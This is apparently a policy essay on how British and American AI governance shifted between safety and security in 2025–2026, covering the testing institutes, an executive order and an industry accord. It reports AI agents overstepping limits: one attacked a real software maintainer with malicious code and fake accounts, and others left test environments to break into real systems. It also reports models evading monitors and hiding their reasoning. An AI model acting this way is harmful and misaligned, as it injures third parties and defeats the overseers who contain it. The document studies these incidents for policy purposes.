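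The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain's institute, which coordinates the network, later wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* that trust in AI and its adoption depend on understanding why systems behave as they do. The members don't describe a threat, either to humanity or to one side, and they didn't give security as the reason for the new name. The name is weak evidence of displacement because they may be running the same tests as before.

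Survival returned to British diplomacy in November 2026. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

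- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The stated threat is to all people, and the main worry is loss of control, which can happen without an enemy. Only the last guardrail mentions adversaries. Burnham relied on a letter in which AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

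In the national part of the same announcement, Burnham described a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, promised to pass a law on cyber security, and cited £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. That part is backed by a bill and fines, while the part about humanity is so far only a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers will seek the international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law. If the G20 refuses, British developers may be subject to neither the agreement nor a dedicated law.

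It could well refuse. Under the American presidency in 2026, the G20 produced a different compact, which opens with productivity, competitiveness and economic growth (G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). The accompanying objectives are voluntary and include sharing information about workforce training (US Department of Commerce, *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives*, 2026). Stan reported that the US would also press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

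Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Britain has some allies in seeking a deal, including Narendra Modi, who had already called for a global compact with human oversight and "safety-by-design", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. But if Sears is right, the result depends mostly on the great powers. In another paper, he concluded that of eight leading states, only China, Russia and the United States could endanger humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI.

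The American and Chinese leaders have sent mixed signals. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi may partly mean control by the Party. Still, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That position is closer to the treaty of 1972 than to the plan of 1946, because it addresses a danger to everyone without requiring either side to give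 up a system or let in inspectors.

### If states hold the power

A sceptic would say that this attention to wording is misplaced, because states control the armies and write the laws, and an appeal to humanity changes nothing unless it suits them. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied the atomic negotiations of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. They found that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or roughly, to treat them as a permanent condition instead of an emergency that somebody must end.

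One reply is that states are not the only ones who can appeal to security. Dalaqua (2013), in *Securing our Survival (SOS)*, describes anti-nuclear activists as the leading voice in a campaign for a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. Campaigners got a treaty banning the weapons in 2017, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it, so this reply only partly succeeds.

A better reply is that national interests can change. Whether a government sees a rival's careless AI project as an opportunity or a danger to itself depends on what its leaders believe about loss of control, and evidence can change those beliefs. If testers showed that the flaw-finding model escapes its limits whoever runs it, a government that cared only about its own country would still have a reason to want its rival to be careful. Appeals to humanity probably work best when they come with such evidence and when the proposed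 agreement doesn't require one side to take all the risk first.

### Emergency powers for humanity

Another objection is that the appeal to humanity's survival might be used to justify too much. Almost any measure can seem proportionate if everyone's survival is at stake, and nobody has been elected to speak for humanity. In the subtitle of *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether the idea means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power". Bertrand Russell, who feared that nuclear war would destroy civilisation, argued in the late 1940s that the West should be ready to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it rejected international control. Yudkowsky's willingness to see rogue data centres bombed has a similar logic.

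Defenders of the third position can answer that national emergencies have the same fault and usually involve more secrecy. A government facing an enemy always has a reason to hide its test results, while a government worried about loss of control anywhere has a reason to publish most of them, though it would still need to withhold details that help attackers. Two of Burnham's guardrails, openness about risks and checks by independent experts, are nearly the opposite of emergency rule.

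But the Manchester Compact avoids the objection partly because it is mild. A version that let an international body stop a training run would need inspectors, penalties and a way to overrule an elected government, and the objection would then apply in full. The best answer is probably to keep such powers narrow. Acheson's advisers wanted to take uranium and dangerous plants out of national hands, an exceptional measure, but they did not ask for authority over anything else.

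## What happened to the British and American AI safety institutes

At the end of 2024, the British and American AI Safety Institutes were doing much the same work. They had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results. Within six months of the o1 report, both had dropped "safety" from their names. Their work since then is about the best evidence available on whether security-driven governance displaces AI safety, though two institutes are a small sample.

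### Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks "with security implications". He had launched a criminal misuse team that would work directly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would also work with a Ministry of Defence laboratory to assess models' scientific abilities. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of his department were handling.

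In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, objects that leaving bias and transparency out of the institute's work risks handing decisions about training data to the biggest internet platforms. The department replied that bias and freedom of speech had never been priorities for the institute. If so, the institute gave up little existing work, although it is less likely to take up these subjects in the future.

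Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was more worried about the security work itself. She feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" would lead to military AI systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

Kyle's letter is evidence against the Center for AI Policy's fear that the new focus would exclude malfunction altogether. Near the end, he cites the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and says that Britain must not ignore these risks.

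The institute's work matched what the minister's letter had said. On 11 March 2025 UK AISI published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and in April it announced 20 grants for research on systemic safety. In July the government announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund led by AISI for outside research on keeping advanced AI in line with its developers' intentions. The institute's 2025 partnership with Google DeepMind includes work on ways to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

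The best evidence that safety survived in Britain comes from one of AISI's own failures. In summer 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It followed up in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had sent malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says nobody was harmed.

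Its researchers then replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model did not attack less often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when they asked about it separately. This is the safety engineer's worry about the flaw-finding model, and it involves no adversary. An institute concerned only with criminals would have had much less reason to run the replay, and one concerned mostly with its reputation might not have published it.

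In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Its testers found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are getting better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning reveals. When testers told models to break out of weak simulated containment, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier models did. The paper's subject is loss of control, though a security agency would also find the results useful.

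AISI has moved closer to the security services. Transformer's July 2026 comparison, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. Khlaaf's worry about industry still applies, since AISI needs companies' permission to test their models and has signed partnerships with several of them. But AISI does find flaws in those companies' models, and OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities it found.

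### The United States

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". In his statement, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, which is close to the opposite of Kyle's reasoning. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

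The centre itself changed less than this suggests. According to Transformer's sources, it kept testing frontier models as it had under President Biden, and its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI.

The bigger change was in what the centre published. Under its old name it had issued reports on the American models Claude and o1. Since the renaming, every evaluation of a particular model in NIST's list of the centre's publications, which may be incomplete, has been of a Chinese model, with American models used for comparison. CAISI also scored one of the Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking, on its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which is a kind of bias, a subject Britain's institute had just dropped.

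The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left in April, and accounts of his departure differ. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites a Commerce official who says only that the department chose to go in another direction while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites the Washington Post's report that the White House had him removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer adds that he had been in the job for four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 20 July that Fall was leaving after three months. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the same day that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had become acting head.

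Meanwhile, the White House had restricted what the centre could publish. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the President's new executive order on frontier models (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI could keep testing and working with other agencies.

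During the pause, the centre still released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and one of Kimi K3, written jointly with AISI, on 23 July. It also published on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. So ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, goes too far in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Outsiders still lack a report on an American model.

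The centre has also worked with security agencies on accidents. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), co-written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The three agencies recommend ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that get round its operator's limits, when neither the operator nor any adversary told it to.

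This is safety in the narrow sense, and an intelligence agency helped to write the definition. The practices include shutting the agent down, checking its containment before restarting it, notifying the government and informing the public. NIST had held a workshop in May on managing AI incidents, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks. Later in November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, so that draft is probably more about misuse.

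By then the White House was taking more direct control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior officials from the centre would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In October Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar and told him to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

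### The four-part test

The centre could use the money, as its budget is much smaller than that of its British counterpart, AISI. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer puts it at $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Transformer's figure for AISI is almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million, roughly in line with the AP's comparison. AISI also has more than three times the centre's staff.

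But the American institute's small budget isn't evidence of a cut, since Congress also allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, when "safety" was still in its name. A House bill from June 2026 would raise the limit to $20 million, the most that House rules permit, and another draft would authorise $100 million.

| What a safety function can lose | AISI | The American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Narrowed in February 2025, when ministers excluded bias and free speech. Loss of control stayed in, with major reports in October and December 2026. | Mixed. New duties from 2025 on foreign competition and foreign regulation; guidance on uninstructed agents in October 2026. |
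| Money and staff | No clear loss. Roughly $80–90 million a year; new safety grants and a £15 million alignment fund in 2025. | No clear loss of money: $10 million a year, as in 2024, plus a loan. Two directors left between April and July 2026, and there is no permanent head. |
| Openness | Kept. Disclosed its own agents' misconduct in 2026. | Reduced in June 2026. Reports on Chinese models and general guidance continue. |
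| Power to delay a release | None before the renaming or after it. | None before the renaming or after it. |

In Britain, AI safety work has narrowed, in the sense defined earlier, but this falls well short of displacement. In the United States, the clearest loss is openness. It is also the loss for which officials reportedly had a security reason, so it matters a great deal whether that reason was good.

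### What secrecy protects

Publishing test results can help attackers, but how much depends on what the testers publish. A score may show an attacker which model to choose. The wording of a prompt that gets past a guardrail helps more, and working attack code helps even more.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) consists mostly of scores. The testers tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent and 30 public jailbreaks, and reported how often the best ones worked. They kept their own test questions private. They did publish one finding that a criminal could use directly, by leaving any sign of malice out of a request. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit and contained nothing overtly malicious. However, anyone who wanted to misuse the model would probably have discovered this in an afternoon, and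 could in any case download the weights and strip out the refusals.

Secrecy is more useful when a model runs only on its developer's servers. Suppose testers discover a phrase that switches off the flaw-finding model's guardrails. If they publish it the same day, anyone with an account can use it until the company fixes the problem. Attackers gain very little if the testers tell the company first and publish after the fix, which is how security researchers have handled ordinary software flaws for decades. This supports delaying publication only until the company has fixed the problem.

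Some material should stay secret permanently. If a model correctly explains in detail how to make a pathogen dangerous, that explanation is still unsafe to publish after the model is fixed. CAISI avoids this problem in its biology tests by reporting how often a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, without publishing the questions or grading whether the answers are correct.

Another reason for secrecy concerns national advantage rather than attackers. Publishing detailed results for the best American models would show Chinese developers what to aim for.

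### What secrecy costs

The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows what people lose when testers stop publishing. Z.ai, the developer, had reported no results on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Without CAISI, a company thinking of building on the model might have had no information about any of these. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of two recent Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that no developer could train on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

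Outside researchers need the details of an evaluation method to catch mistakes. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. It also notes that GLM-5.2 scores 5–10% lower in mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. If the method were secret, nobody outside the government could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from the choice of prompt.

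Legislators have to decide how much money and authority the centre should have, which is hard if they can't see its work. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, had already asked in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. Budd praises the NSA's expertise and warns about foreign states stealing American technology or poisoning its data. He still wants the centre's research published "to the extent possible", because open findings help later researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In his view, secrecy should be the exception, and officials should have to justify each use of it.

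If the test results are secret, displacement is also hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether the testers are still looking for malfunction. The public record would look the same whether the centre was doing excellent work on American models that stray from their tasks or had quietly dropped the subject.

### Publishing part of it

Officials can publish part of what they find, and the centre has done so. The GLM-5.2 assessment names the American models it uses for comparison. On a test of building exploits, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Six days after its release, the text of the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by NIST and AISI gave only an average for "the most cyber-capable models". Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

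That average shows how Kimi K3 compares with the frontier, but a hospital that uses an American model can't learn from it whether its own supplier's product is the dangerous one. Perhaps nobody intended this. A better compromise would be to name each model, give the broad result and state whether the developer has fixed the problem, but withhold the method until it is fixed. That would give buyers most of what they need without helping attackers much.

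AISI faces the same attackers as its American counterpart and has published more freely. In July it released its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability, and found that the gap had shrunk during the year (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). AISI presumably withholds plenty too, but its example suggests that the dangers of publishing did not require Washington to withhold as much as it did.

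### Four possible causes

Security was the reported reason for the pause in publication, but what the centre published afterwards doesn't fit that reason very well. It released Mythos Preview's hacking scores less than six weeks later, which is odd if officials were afraid of revealing what Mythos could do. A wish to protect American advantage fits better, since the reports that continued are ones in which Chinese models do worse. I would not rely on this too much, though, because the centre seems to have published no separate report on an American model in the year before the pause either.

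Dislike of regulation explains the renaming better than security does, since Lutnick more or less gave it as his reason. It may also help explain why testing has stayed voluntary. But it does not explain well why the same administration began asking companies in the summer of 2026 for access to their models up to 30 days before release, since a government that simply wanted less scrutiny would not have done that.

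Industry influence is harder to assess. Critics cited by the Associated Press worry about deference to technology companies, and companies benefit from a tester that can't stop a release. But OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the pause, and later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. If the Washington Post's account of Burns's removal is right, the White House was acting out of hostility to an AI company.

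Infighting explains a surprising amount of CAISI's loss of influence, and an office can lose influence this way without anyone having decided that safety matters less. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. According to The Information, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross in about April to help manage the centre, and by October a White House official was blaming poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the decision to move its leaders. Transformer describes the centre as peripheral to the summer's decisions on Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline.

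However, infighting and security are partly linked causes. Senior officials would hardly have fought over a $10 million office unless they had come to see model testing as a matter of national security. Security concerns may therefore have indirectly reduced the centre's independence by giving officials a reason to control it.

### What two cases can prove

A turn to security does not always displace safety. After Britain put "security" in its AI institute's name, gave it a criminal misuse team and brought in a director from the intelligence world, the institute did some of its most substantial work on loss of control.

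The American case can't show that security displaces safety when conditions are bad enough, because several possible causes were at work within a few months of each other. The centre had already stopped reporting on American models while its political leadership was talking about innovation. The October guidance on control incidents even supports the opposing view that security agencies can give safety work more weight.

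Two cases also cannot show why the results differed. The British institute has far more money than the American one and better connections within its own government. British ministers also risk less from its criticism, which falls mostly on American companies and so does little harm to British industry. An American report that embarrassed OpenAI might upset both a large employer and the officials who want the United States to look unbeatable.

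Better evidence could come from the centre's guidance, which asks companies to notify the government of control incidents and to share information publicly. Sooner or later, the centre will probably investigate an American model for straying from its task. If it then publishes a report naming the model, as AISI did with Mythos 5, the loss of openness in 2026 will look temporary.

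## How Washington responded to dangerous models in 2026

While the American testing centre was losing influence, the White House was making its own policy on frontier models. In the spring, officials worried that attackers would use AI to break into computers. By late summer, AI companies were also reporting that their agents had broken into real systems without being told to. The Trump administration acted on both dangers, but in quite different ways. A government that cared only about adversaries would have acted on the first and neglected the second.

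### An order about hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the administration's change of approach to Mythos and says OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber increased the concern. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

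Much of the order is ordinary cyber defence. It gave agencies 30 days to make the protection of military and civilian networks a priority. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. Prosecutors were to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 deals with the models themselves. As the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets it out, the process has five steps:

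1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
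5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

If the company that makes the flaw-finding model took part, the NSA would learn how well the model breaks into computer systems, and some banks and power companies could use it to fix their own software before criminals had access. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous tool, but whatever the NSA found, section 3 would give it no power to stop the company from selling the model afterwards.

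### What the benchmark leaves out

Only skill at attacking computers makes a model "covered". A model that excelled at designing pathogens, or that often ignored its instructions, would fall outside the scheme if it was mediocre at hacking. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, complains that the order also leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift from the AI safety concerns of President Biden's 2023 order towards AI security.

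A cyber test has some value against accidents, since a model that can't break into a hospital can't do so by mistake. A high score would give the makers of the flaw-finding model reason to contain it carefully. But the score doesn't measure how often a model strays from its task, so two models with the same score could behave very differently.

It is less clear that the order displaced anything. Trump had revoked Biden's order well over a year before Mythos, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the old one. So in June, a government that had cut AI oversight because it disliked regulation was restoring part of it for security reasons. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not cover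 every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of the work under section 3, and NIST's director is one of several officials they consult. This change in leadership matters because agencies mostly test for risks they already worry about. Within days, officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

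### Ninety days become thirty

An earlier outline of the order asked for 90 days of access. Defense One reports that the administration dropped a stricter version two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. The danger from Mythos had not shrunk in that time, so this is about the clearest evidence in the episode that industry's preferences shaped the policy. The change hurt security as well as safety, because testers lost 60 days in which they might have found either kind of problem.

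Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared benchmark, but repairing the flaws that a model finds could easily take longer. The Congressional Research Service lists three possible gaps in the scheme: a short review, developers who decline to take part, and a definition of "covered" that is too narrow. A voluntary test could also penalise the most cooperative developers, because a company that waits for the government may lose ground to a rival that does not.

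The final order states that section 3 does not authorise agencies to impose licences, and a later section preserves the powers they already have. Defense One describes the order as forbidding agencies to impose licences, but the text does not go that far. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers to impose its licence requirement on Anthropic.

### An unpublished framework

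The White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary set of cybersecurity assessments, completed weeks after rogue agents had broken into real companies. Officials could have used those weeks to add tests for unprompted break-ins, but they had only 60 days to produce the whole framework, and Trump's instructions covered only cyber abilities.

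The White House did not publish the framework. On 9 September ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Trump with 27 other organisations to ask for its release. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress and Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions, but made three arguments for publishing its standards, structure and operational details:

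- A government that sees the most powerful models first may be able to restrict everybody else's access to them, so the public should know the rules it follows.
- If only the largest companies know what the framework requires, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage.
- Congress is writing its own AI rules and needs to know what the administration is already doing.

The letter closes by appealing to the American lead over China, which suggests that its writers understood what persuades this White House.

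Hickok concedes there is a reason to classify the benchmark, since a published one could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. This justifies hiding the test questions, but it is a much weaker reason to hide the rules, such as how long a review lasts or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. Hickok also points out that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give any role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

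Secrecy also weakens the case against the framework, because critics who say it ignores accidents can base that claim only on the order and officials' statements.

### When the agents broke in

That summer's incidents had no human attacker behind them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. In its September assessment of the four Claude cases, Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The safety engineer had feared this kind of incident from the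 flaw-finding model.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, whose place on the White House's later list goes to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

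1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
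4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

The first layer is safety in the narrow sense and is probably the best evidence that the incidents caused the policy. The June order contained nothing like it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far.

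However, the only accident mentioned in the layers is one that looks like an attack. The named areas are also the ones security agencies care about. Suppose an agent with full permission to work on a hospital's computers deletes the patient records by mistake. It has not hacked anything, so the company would need to read "alignment" broadly to count this as a failure of its controls.

The layers seem fairly well chosen for the incidents that had already happened. An auditor who inspected Anthropic's test environments might have noticed that they were connected to the internet. OpenAI's case is harder. Basu cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that senior people at OpenAI dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. A second internal team would not help much if executives ignored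 it too, but a board committee that heard the warnings directly might help if its members were willing to overrule management.

### Dates without penalties

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with administration officials. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have had the board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor had completed an assessment.

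The December statement keeps the focus on accidents. It says the controls should monitor alignment so that models do not enter systems "in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Very little is known about enforcement, and there may be little of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and no penalty is publicly known. Each company picks its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's own board. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish the findings, or to tell the government or the victim when an agent escapes its control, which is a serious omission. Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government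 did not hear of it until September. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends notifying the government of such incidents, but it is also voluntary.

The accord might still have some force. Its text, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so a company that ignores the accord gives Congress a reason to legislate. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies that mislead their customers, which might include one that advertised an audit it never had. No official seems to have threatened such a lawsuit.

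### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. In November, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton would also run the White House cyber office until the Senate confirms a permanent head.

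Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, describes the group's purpose as addressing the security risks of AI while keeping America competitive. That description leaves out safety, but the group's agenda has been broader. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it commissioned a report from the President's council of science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and what Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, calls "model control and accountability". On 12 November the members discussed AI-powered cyberattacks. The December meeting that set the accord's deadlines was mainly about companies' control of their own models. So a task force led by an intelligence chief has spent some of its time on accidents. Its own report, on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them, is not due until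 about mid-February 2027.

CISA, the civilian agency that protects federal networks and helps hospitals and utilities defend theirs, has been missing from the public discussion of the task force. Experts interviewed in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force might have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency had seemed peripheral even in June, although Trump's order gave it several jobs. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that officials were still deciding whether to let CISA use Mythos to scan agencies' networks, about two months after Anthropic had announced the model.

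None of the three positions predicts this very well. If security were simply crowding out safety, CISA, the main civilian defender against hackers, would probably have gained influence. Instead, the White House seems to have preferred intelligence and economic officials to an agency it did not want to rely on. That preference could also harm safety, because the likely victims of a stray AI agent are organisations that CISA already knows.

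### Why officials preferred promises

The administration usually defends the voluntary approach by arguing that rules would slow American companies down. The June order opens by crediting the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. At the September signing, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

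One of the better reasons for acting without a law is speed. Officials finished a testing framework in 60 days, and the companies signed the accord within three weeks of Anthropic's latest disclosure. Congress could hardly have passed a law in that time, and a law written in June would probably have covered hacking by people but not by AI agents.

Another benefit is candour. In November the task force discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks "without fear of legal consequences" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, 2026). The same reasoning applies to AI companies. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents, and might have said less if each disclosure had put a licence at risk. But the delay in telling Australia shows that goodwill isn't always enough. A legal duty to report, with protection for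 those who report promptly, would keep most of this benefit.

The government also has limited capacity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing appropriations and leaves it unclear who will pay for some of the new work. A licensing office with too few testers might delay harmless models and still miss dangerous ones.

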